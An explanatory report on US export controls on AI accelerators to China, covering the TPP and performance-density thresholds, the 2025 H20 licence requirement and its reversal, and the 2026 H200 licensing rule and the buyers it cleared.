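# US Loosening of AI Chip Exports to China: the H20 Ban, Its Reversal and the H200 Approval

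## How US export controls classify AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to obtain a government licence before they ship the most powerful artificial-intelligence chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for such chips, designed slower versions for its Chinese customers, and the government widened the rules to cover most of them. In 2025 the government demanded a licence for the H20, the chip Nvidia was then selling in China, but within months it agreed to allow sales in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mostly on a few numbers from its data sheet, which indicate its usefulness for some tasks better than for others.

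### What the chips do

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that GPUs suit AI because the core of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can perform many multiplications at once. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The numbers range from 64 or 32 bits down to 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take less memory and the chip can process more of them each second.

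High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and hold the model while it runs. Its capacity is how much data it can hold, and its bandwidth is how much data can move between it and the processor each second.

AI developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing an enormous body of data and gradually adjusting the model's internal values, called parameters. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that must constantly exchange partial results, so the links between chips matter as well as the chips' speed. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. A language model produces its answer in small pieces, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each piece. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can therefore be quite good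 at inference but poor value for training.

### From the chip to the licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and issues licences. An exporter first checks whether the US export rules cover its product. The foreign direct product rules extend US jurisdiction to chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, so they can cover Nvidia's accelerators, which TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. The exporter then looks up the product's code on the Commerce Control List. AI chips above set performance limits have the code 3A090, and computers containing them have the code 4A090. The code and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

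A licence requirement means that an exporter may ship only with permission, and a separate review policy governs how officials decide. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to agree. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts against stated conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which created the 3A090 code, set a presumption of denial for most applications to send these products to China. It kept case-by-case review for semiconductor manufacturing items going to plants in China run by companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. For those applications, officials would weigh the level of technology, the customers and the compliance plans.

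The licence requirement is separate from the policy for reviewing applications, so the government can open the Chinese market to a chip while leaving it on the control list. It did this for the H200 in January 2026. Nvidia still needs a licence to export the chip to China, but officials no longer review applications with a presumption of denial.

As of August 2026, Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations require applicants for an AI chip licence to submit a purchase order or equivalent contract and state the combined computing performance of each item they want to export. BIS will generally license no more chips than the purchase order lists.

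### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

BIS gave military reasons for the 2022 controls, among them weapons design and faster battlefield decisions, and added China's use of AI for surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security put a chip under control only if it met two conditions together:

- a computing score of 4,800 or more, found by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers; and
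- a rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more for exchanging data with other chips, not counting traffic to and from memory.

Multiplying by bit length puts arithmetic at different precisions on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip of 2020, fell just within the controls. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Since a chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled, Nvidia only had to cut the link speed, which it lowered to 400 gigabytes per second. It kept the computing speed the same and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the newer H100 to make the H800, which showed the rule's weakness more clearly. The H800 kept the H100's 16-bit speed, worth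 a score of about 15,800, more than three times the computing limit, but exporters could ship it to China without a licence because its links were slow enough.

Slower links hamper a training cluster, but engineers can work around some of the loss. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the Chinese company DeepSeek relied on H800s for its V3 and R1 models. They see this as a sign that the controls created pressure and that China was able to innovate under it.

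### The 2023 limits and the H20

By 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that chips outside its 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from that November, dropped the condition on links between chips and relied only on two measures of computing performance.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a tidier version of the 2022 score:

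TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts one multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Exporters must use the highest speed the manufacturer claims and, if a chip supports several bit lengths, the one that gives the highest TPP. They may not use the inflated speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data. Since 2023, BIS has counted only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. The 2022 rule used the longest input or output, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds up the results in 32 bits, as many AI chips do, could score twice as high on a literal reading.

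For the H20, the chip Nvidia brought out after the 2023 rule, the sum is short. Its reported peak is 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 74 trillion multiply-accumulates:

TPP = 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the answer is the same.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only processor silicon made with advanced (non-planar) transistors. BIS added it to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The A100, for example, has a TPP of 4,992 on 826 square millimetres, a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be about 6.0, so it would still fall under the strictest control.

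The thresholds for data-centre chips combine the two measures, with separate codes for a stricter and a milder tier.

| Control code | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Exporting a data-centre chip classified as 3A090.a to China required a licence, and applications faced a presumption of denial. For 3A090.b chips, exporters could instead notify the Bureau of Industry and Security before shipping and proceed if it raised no objection within 25 days, provided the chip was not for a military user. 3A090 did not cover chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, if their TPP was below 4,800.

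The A800 and H800 were now both well inside the strict tier, regardless of the speed of their links. The H20 is just outside both tiers. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400 but above 1,600, so its density also matters. Nvidia used the full-sized Hopper die (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200), which is about 814 square millimetres, and disabled most of its computing power. The large die keeps the density down to 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. The same TPP on a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have put the H20 in the milder tier. It is hard to explain why Nvidia would disable so much of such a large chip unless it designed the H20 to fit the limits in the table above.

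In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries that might serve as transit points, with a presumption of approval for most of them. It applied the requirement to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China as well, wherever they operate. Renting was harder to control, because a Chinese developer can use chips in a foreign data centre over the internet without importing anything. BIS acknowledged this concern but at that stage only asked for comments on possible rules.

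### What the 2023 limits did not measure

Neither TPP nor performance density accounts for memory. BIS had also dropped the condition on links, so it no longer limited how fast a chip could exchange data with neighbouring chips. Nvidia took advantage of this with the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's 16-bit computing speed but a higher reported memory bandwidth, about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35.

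A rough calculation shows why that matters for inference. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate one token (a short piece of text) for one user, an H20 has to read all of it, which takes about 17.5 milliseconds at 4 terabytes per second. The arithmetic, about two operations per parameter, would take less than half a millisecond at the chip's peak 8-bit speed. The processor therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for memory, and a chip with six times the TPP and the same memory would be barely faster. Arithmetic speed matters more when the chip processes a long prompt or serves many users at once, since one read of the parameters then serves all of them. Even so, a TPP limit restrains inference much less than it restrains training.

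BIS had aimed the 2023 thresholds at chips useful for training advanced models, and arithmetic performance was a reasonable measure for that purpose. The omission of memory matters more now. Jin and colleagues describe competition in AI as expanding from the development of frontier models to large-scale inference. Memory has also become scarcer relative to computing speed on the chips themselves. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

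The government extended the controls to memory in stages. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) began controlling HBM as a component, but not memory already packaged inside a finished accelerator, and the H20 still needed no licence. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 and for chips matching its memory or link bandwidth. The January 2026 rule then set ceilings on memory bandwidth and TPP, both high enough to admit the H200. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the loosening could cut the performance gap between restricted and exportable chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

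The main events from April 2025 to January 2026 run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US government requires a licence for H20 sales to China |
| July 2025 | Nvidia announces that the government has promised to grant H20 licences |
| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to hand over 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China |
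| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review |
| January 2026 | President Trump imposes a 25 percent tariff that covers China-bound H200s passing through the United States |

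## The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 and its reversal

Under the 2023 limits, Nvidia could ship the H20 to China without a licence because the chip's TPP and performance density were both just low enough. On 9 April 2025, the US government left those limits unchanged but told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. Officials granted none until August, and the licences they then issued led to very few sales.

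### The notice to Nvidia

Some members of Congress had wanted the H20 restricted since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. That month, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, urged the White House to consider restricting the chip.

US officials told Nvidia about the licence requirement on 9 April 2025, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to shareholders signed on 15 April. On 14 April they added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Yet on 11 April, two days after officials first told Nvidia, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics ran a headline reporting that the government had decided against further limits after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club.

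The requirement covered exports to China, Hong Kong and Macau, to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places. It applied to the H20 and to any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof".

The 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth or the speed of links between chips. The H20 has faster memory than the H100 and exchanges data with neighbouring chips at the same reported speed, 900 gigabytes per second. Cutting only a chip's arithmetic speed, as Nvidia had done, would no longer keep it free of control. The new requirement is loosely worded, at least in Nvidia's summary. It gives no threshold other than the H20's own figures, so it is unclear whether a chip with faster memory but slower links would need a licence.

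Nvidia reported that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China. That reason closely fits a power the Bureau of Industry and Security has under US export rules. Since 2022 those rules have restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers, including exports of chips that otherwise need no licence. They also allow the bureau to impose a licence requirement by notifying a company, without publishing a rule.

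The export regulations also define a supercomputer broadly, as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The H20's reported 32-bit speed is 44 trillion operations per second, so about 4,500 of them would reach the threshold, and they would easily fit in that space. A large commercial AI cluster can therefore be a supercomputer under US rules, even if it only runs chatbots.

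AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, had its own chip for China, the MI308. The Reuters article *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reported that the Commerce Department had confirmed that the new requirement also covered the MI308 and equivalent chips. The next day, AMD warned investors of charges of up to about $800 million.

Investors treated the notice to Nvidia as a ban. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell almost 7 percent in after-hours trading and wrote that the company could no longer export the H20 to Chinese customers. Nvidia could still apply for licences, but this made no difference until August.

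### What the requirement cost Nvidia

Nvidia said in its April notice that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter to 27 April. Colette Kress, the company's chief financial officer, said the charge was lower than expected because Nvidia had been able to reuse some of the materials.

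The charge represents money Nvidia had spent or promised to suppliers for chips it no longer expected to sell. It had designed the H20 primarily for China, and few customers with access to an H100 would want a chip with so much less computing speed. Richard Windsor, an analyst cited by Mobile World Live in April, thought Nvidia was unlikely to find buyers elsewhere. The charge cut Nvidia's adjusted gross margin for the quarter from 71.3 percent to 61.0 percent.

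Nvidia also lost sales. In the first quarter affected, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8.0 billion more in the following quarter. The total is about $10.5 billion, though the larger part is Nvidia's own estimate of what it would have sold. Adding the $4.5 billion write-off would presumably count some losses twice, because many of the chips written off were likely ones Nvidia had hoped to sell.

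Nvidia could afford the loss. Its revenue for the quarter rose 69 percent from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion, and its net income was $18.8 billion after the charge. It forecast revenue of about $45 billion for the next quarter, compared with about $53 billion if it could have kept selling the H20 to China.

### How many H20s China had bought

Nvidia has published H20 revenue but not the number of chips sold, so any count depends on the price. Reuters reported early in 2024 that distributors in China were quoting $12,000 to $15,000 per chip. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) put H20 revenue for 2024 at about $12 billion to $15 billion. Dividing revenue by price gives a range of 800,000 to 1.25 million chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 1 million for the year.

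The $4.6 billion in revenue from early 2025 adds 310,000 to 380,000 chips at the same prices, so China had probably bought between 1.1 million and 1.6 million H20s before the requirement took effect. The true number could be somewhat lower, because Nvidia also sells the H20 on boards that hold eight chips and the switches connecting them, and some of the revenue may have come from the switches.

Demand for the H20 was growing quickly when the government imposed the licence requirement. By Nvidia's figures, the company would otherwise have sold $7.1 billion of H20s in one quarter and about $8.0 billion in the next. That total of about $15.1 billion in six months is at least as much as it sold in the whole of 2024. The lost sales come to 700,000 to 875,000 chips, close to the 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s that Reuters reported in July 2025, which suggests that the price range is about right.

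The April requirement came too late to keep the H20 out of China, but it prevented a large increase in the number of H20s there. Chinese companies kept the chips they had but could not legally import more for the next few months.

### The reversal in July 2025

Huang campaigned openly against the requirement. At a trade fair in Taipei in May, he called the US chip controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He put the Chinese market at about $50 billion, an estimate Fortune (2025) repeated in August. In July he met Trump at the White House. A few days later, on 14 July, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had assured it of licences. AMD said the Commerce Department would also move forward with its licence applications for the MI308.

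The two governments had spent those months bargaining over other exports. On 4 April China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and magnets made with them. Carmakers and arms manufacturers depend on these magnets, and some factories outside China soon ran short. American and Chinese negotiators agreed a tariff truce in Geneva in May. In June they met in London and agreed a framework under which China would approve rare earth exports and the United States would lift some of its restrictions.

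After Nvidia's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 had been part of the deal over magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a negotiating chip that the United States had used in Geneva and London.

It isn't clear how much the H20 contributed to the deal. Both men had an interest in presenting a concession to Nvidia as a gain for the country, and Nvidia had been lobbying for the same outcome. Beijing began to discourage purchases of the H20 within weeks, which is odd for a government that had just bargained for the chip. China may have wanted the principle of looser controls more than it wanted this chip, or the H20 may have been a minor item whose importance American officials exaggerated afterwards.

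### The argument over selling the H20

Making the administration's case on CNBC on 15 July, Lutnick described the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". The stack is the chips and the software that runs on them, above all CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Developers who have written and tuned programs for CUDA have to redo some of that work to switch to another company's chips, so Nvidia's past sales help it make new ones. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that without Nvidia the whole Chinese market would go to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips.

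Kress made much the same argument to investors in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that August. She said American AI technology could become the world standard if the company competed everywhere, and that every licensed sale would benefit the US economy. She also said Nvidia wanted approval to sell China chips from its Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H20.

Moolenaar objected to the reversal in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July. He argued that the Commerce Department had been right to stop the H20 because the chip was powerful and cost-effective for inference, and far better than anything China could produce. Krishnamoorthi complained that the decision contradicted the administration's own position on export controls.

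Ten days later, twenty former officials and policy specialists also wrote to Lutnick, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They denied that the H20 was outdated and claimed that it beat the H100 at inference. They warned that the chips would support China's military and that making more of them for China would worsen the US shortage of AI chips.

Much of this dispute depends on whether the chips are compared by computing speed or by memory bandwidth. The 1.1 to 1.6 million H20s that China had bought were equivalent to only about 165,000 to 240,000 H100s in 16-bit computing speed, but to 1.3 to 1.9 million in memory bandwidth. Lutnick's ranking makes sense for training, but memory bandwidth is the better guide when a model is generating answers for a few users at a time. The former officials' comparison with the H100 therefore holds for some inference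 work but not all.

The administration never really answered the point about inference. In April it had singled out the H20 for its memory and link bandwidth, and neither had changed by July. Inference was also becoming a larger part of the business. When Nvidia published its results in May, Huang told investors that AI systems were generating ten times as many tokens as a year earlier. Chips that generate tokens well, such as the H20, were becoming more useful to China, though officials in Washington called the H20 weak.

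Huang argued that China's armed forces would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Nvidia also said the H20 would not enhance anyone's military capabilities. These arguments may hold for the army's own purchases, but they do little to address the worry that a civilian company could use H20s to develop a model that the army could then use.

The objection about shortages was weaker, at least at first, because Nvidia already had hundreds of thousands of finished H20s in stock, and selling them would have taken nothing from American customers. The objection applied better to new production. Reuters reported in late July that Nvidia had ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC, and these would need advanced memory and manufacturing capacity that could also be used for other customers' chips.

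Keeping Chinese developers on American technology requires them to expect a steady supply. The US government had cut off the H20 for "the indefinite future" in April, then promised in July to restore it. A Chinese company deciding which chips to write its software for could hardly count on a steadier supply over the next few years, even if it preferred CUDA.

### The licences of August 2025 and the sales that followed

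In July the government kept the licence requirement but began to approve applications. According to Nvidia, officials started reviewing them in late July, and a few Chinese customers had licences by 27 August, but the company had not yet shipped anything under those licences. By then officials expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales. Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its forecast for the quarter to October, though Kress said they could reach $2 billion to $5 billion if geopolitical issues eased.

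Nvidia had meanwhile found one customer outside China, which bought about $650 million of H20s in the quarter to July. Windsor's doubts about other markets had been mostly right, since this sale was small compared with the $8 billion that Nvidia had expected to lose in China that quarter. Nvidia reported that its total H20 revenue fell by about $4 billion from $4.6 billion the previous quarter, so the sale outside China accounts for practically all the remaining H20 revenue.

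The Chinese orders did not follow. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, Kress said the H20 brought in about $50 million in the quarter to October and blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition for the lack of large orders. Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's quarterly report gives the same figure for all H20 revenue under the licences up to that point. Nvidia's annual report in early 2026 put the total at about $60 million.

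The table converts revenue into numbers of chips using the 2024 price range of $12,000 to $15,000 per chip. The last quarter's figure is the difference between two rounded totals.

| Period | H20 revenue | Approximate chips | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12–15 billion | 800,000–1,250,000 | Mainly China |
| Late January to early April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 310,000–380,000 | Mainly China |
| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | $650 million | 43,000–54,000 | One customer outside China |
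| Quarter to 26 October 2025 | About $50 million | 3,300–4,200 | Licensed customers in China |
| Quarter to 25 January 2026 | About $10 million | Under 1,000 | Licensed customers in China |

China thus bought perhaps 4,000 to 5,000 H20s under the August licences, less than half a percent of what it had bought before April. That is about enough for one system at the 32-bit supercomputer limit, and far too few to affect which software Chinese developers use. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, when the H200 was also on offer, Hopper chips shipped to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue (Nvidia, 2026).

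## The H200 decision and the licensing rule of January 2026

In the autumn of 2025, while H20 sales failed to recover, Nvidia pressed the US government to let it sell China a better chip. The government chose the H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that lets officials approve sales if Nvidia certifies certain facts about the chip, its supply to American customers and its Chinese buyers.

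### From a Blackwell proposal to the H200

Nvidia had hoped to sell China a weaker version of its Blackwell chip, and in August 2025 Trump said he might allow one with 30 to 50 percent less performance. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials blocked the idea shortly before Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October, according to the Wall Street Journal's reporting in Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia’s H200 Chip to China*. David Sacks and Howard Lutnick, who had defended the H20 sales in July, backed the H200 as a compromise that they thought would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without helping China overtake the United States in AI.

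Jensen Huang met Trump in early December to discuss the H200. On 8 December Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could ship it to "approved customers" in China and that the government would take 25 percent. He promised conditions "that allow for continued strong national security", according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Blackwell chips and the Rubin generation due to follow them stayed off limits.

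The administration presented the sales as good for security as well as business. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Officials also seem to have hoped that the H200 would slow China's efforts to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

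Lutnick had defended the H20 partly by calling it weak, but that argument does not apply to the H200. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, which the government had kept out of China since 2022, and has larger, faster memory. Aaron Bartnick, a technology and security official in the Biden White House, told the Journal that the decision was shortsighted and that the United States seemed to have received little in return. Some analysts had suspected that Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 to get a better chip, and the H200 approval came within about four months.

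### Which chips and which exports qualify

The conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Officials review applications case by case if the chip has:

- a TPP below 21,000; and
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The bandwidth figure includes all the memory the processor reads from, whether in the same package or elsewhere on the board, unless BIS already counts that traffic toward the chip's links. A manufacturer therefore cannot get under the ceiling by moving some memory away from the processor.

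| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS appears to have set the TPP ceiling to fit AMD's MI325X, which it names alongside the H200. The MI325X is only about 100 points below the ceiling, which therefore also allows a chip about a third faster than the H200. Applicants must also declare the chip's link speed, in-package memory capacity and peak power consumption, but BIS sets no maximum for any of these. Nvidia can therefore sell the H200 with its links at full speed, although link speed was one of the two things BIS restricted in 2022.

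BIS also says in the rule's summary that the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but the amended regulations do not include that condition. If Nvidia or AMD later launched a chip with specifications just under both ceilings, it would fail the test in the summary but could pass the one in the regulations once American customers had bought enough units.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. Officials still presume denial if Nvidia ships H200s directly from Taiwan to China, so it has to bring the chips to the United States first. They also presume denial for exports to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. ByteDance, for instance, has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre near Beijing than for one in Malaysia, where American officials could probably inspect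 the chips more easily.

### The 50 percent cap and the supply certification

An applicant must show that exports of a chip to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of its shipments to American customers. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security compares the quantities shipped, but in the regulation it compares their total TPP. The two measures give the same result for a single model, because every unit has the same TPP, but they could differ if one application covered several models.

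The American side of the comparison has three restrictions:

- It covers the same product, so Nvidia's Blackwell sales do not raise the limit for the H200.
- It covers only chips that customers in the United States bought for use there. An H200 that an American cloud company installs in Ireland does not count.
- It runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application.

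Because the count is cumulative, Nvidia could draw on American H200 sales since 2024 as soon as the rule took effect, and the limit can only rise. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that Nvidia had sold around 2 million H200s in the United States. That would allow about 1 million for China, half the American total. The cap also discourages companies from making special versions for China, because a chip like the H800 could not qualify without American sales.

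The applicant must then certify that the exports will not delay any existing or new American order, allowing for normal lead times. This includes orders for the company's other advanced chips as well as the one it wants to export. The applicant must also certify that the Chinese orders will not divert factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users.

The promise about factory capacity is hard to test. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related processes, and in March 2026 Nvidia was restarting H200 production to supply China. Outsiders cannot easily establish whether those production slots would "otherwise" have made Blackwell chips for Americans, because that depends on how Nvidia and TSMC would have used them. The certification refers to foundries, which make processors, but does not mention the factories that make high-bandwidth memory, so a memory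 shortage would matter only if it delayed an American order.

### Checks on buyers and their customers

Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. None of the companies in the transaction may be on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's main trade blacklist. The Bureau of Industry and Security extends these bans to remote access, so a buyer may not rent the chips over the internet to a Chinese military laboratory.

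Most of the information for these checks comes from the company that ultimately receives the chips, which must describe how it secures its building and screens customers. If it plans to rent out computing power, the applicant must give BIS a list of intended customers that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela. For a large Chinese cloud company, the list could contain thousands of names and would be out of date almost immediately.

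BIS also bars cloud companies and their customers from transferring the weights (parameters) of models they train to users not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would require it to get BIS's permission before publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS would probably struggle to find out which chips Alibaba had used, since the company could say it had trained the model on others.

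### Independent testing in the United States

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not have a financial stake in the exporter or the buyer, or belong to a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo. It may test a sample that it selects itself. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters must then find another before they can use the easier review.

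BIS said in its January press release that the tests would verify the chips' "performance and security", but the rule only covers their technical capabilities, including TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. Testing these guards against a manufacturer shipping a better chip under the H200's name, but Nvidia had published the H200's specifications and sold it widely for almost two years. The requirement to test the chips in the United States probably has a larger practical effect, because it reinforces the practice of routing them through the country, where the government collects its 25 percent tariff.

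### One application from order to shipment

To buy 10,000 H200s, for example, a Chinese cloud company would give Nvidia a purchase order, a description of its security and customer checks, and a list of the companies that will rent the chips. Nvidia would add the chip's specifications, its American sales figures and its evidence on supply, then file everything through the BIS online licensing system. If Nvidia has not finished the certifications, it can promise to submit them before the chips leave the United States.

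ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) warned clients of the extra compliance work and the risk of certifying so much. An American exporter has to vouch for facts known mainly to its Chinese customer. BIS estimated that each application would take 29.7 minutes, its standard figure for the form, and expected about 100 more applications a year.

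The Commerce Department then reviews the application with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Disagreements among them can delay a licence even after the president has endorsed the sales. In February 2026, about two months after Trump's announcement, Tanna and Mishra's *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* relayed a Financial Times report that the Commerce Department had finished its analysis but the State Department was still pressing for tougher restrictions.

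Once the US government approves the licence, Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States and pays the tariff. The laboratory tests a sample, and Nvidia sends the results to BIS. The chips can then go to the cloud company directly or through an approved distributor or server maker. The Chinese government must also let them in, and for months it mostly did not.

### The licences granted in 2026

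The government does not publish a list of licences, so the names on them come from leaks, documents and company statements. On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified to a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In March Huang said Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq*, 2026).

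The first buyers' names came out in May, when a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), said the US government had approved about ten Chinese companies. In July, *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show* (Hindustan Times) added three more. By November the total had reached about two dozen, according to *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* (Tom's Hardware).

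| First reported | Company | Reported permission |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com | Buy H200s |
| May 2026 | Lenovo, Foxconn | Distribute H200s |
| July 2026 | ZTE Kangxun Telecom | Buy H200s |
| July 2026 | Maginfra | Buy H200s, apparently to build servers for others |
| July 2026 | A subsidiary of Kingsoft | Use AMD chips that compete with the H200 |
| November 2026 | Baidu, BYD, Tesla Shanghai | Buy Nvidia chips |
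| November 2026 | Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology, Shanghai Jiatang | Buy H200s |
| November 2026 | New Matrix | Build servers with H200s |

Two of Reuters' sources said in May that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 chips. In August, Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* put the limit at 100,000. At those limits, ten buyers could have bought a total of 750,000 to 1 million H200s. That is roughly as many as the 50 percent cap would allow if the think tank's estimate of American sales is right. By August, Chinese companies had received only a small fraction of that total.

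### Empty offices and blacklisted relatives

In November 2026 the New York Times reported, in an article that also appeared in The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), that several licensed companies had ties to firms the US government had blacklisted or to Chinese military suppliers. The article's main example was New Matrix, which the Commerce Department had cleared to assemble H200s into servers. The company was 17 months old. When the department approved it, its registered address was a compound on the outskirts of Beijing where thousands of other companies are registered on paper.

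New Matrix later changed its address to an office in a Beijing industrial park. The reporters found the office empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had no record of it. The company's website listed no staff or job openings.

Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm, and its founder, Li Bin. The Commerce Department put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024 for helping the Chinese government acquire companies with sensitive chip technology. Two analysts who examined the records for the Times believed New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road.

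The Times had reported in September on Maginfra, another server assembler, whose office held a few chairs and empty desks. Analysts believed Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023 for working with the Chinese military. The two companies share personnel and patents.

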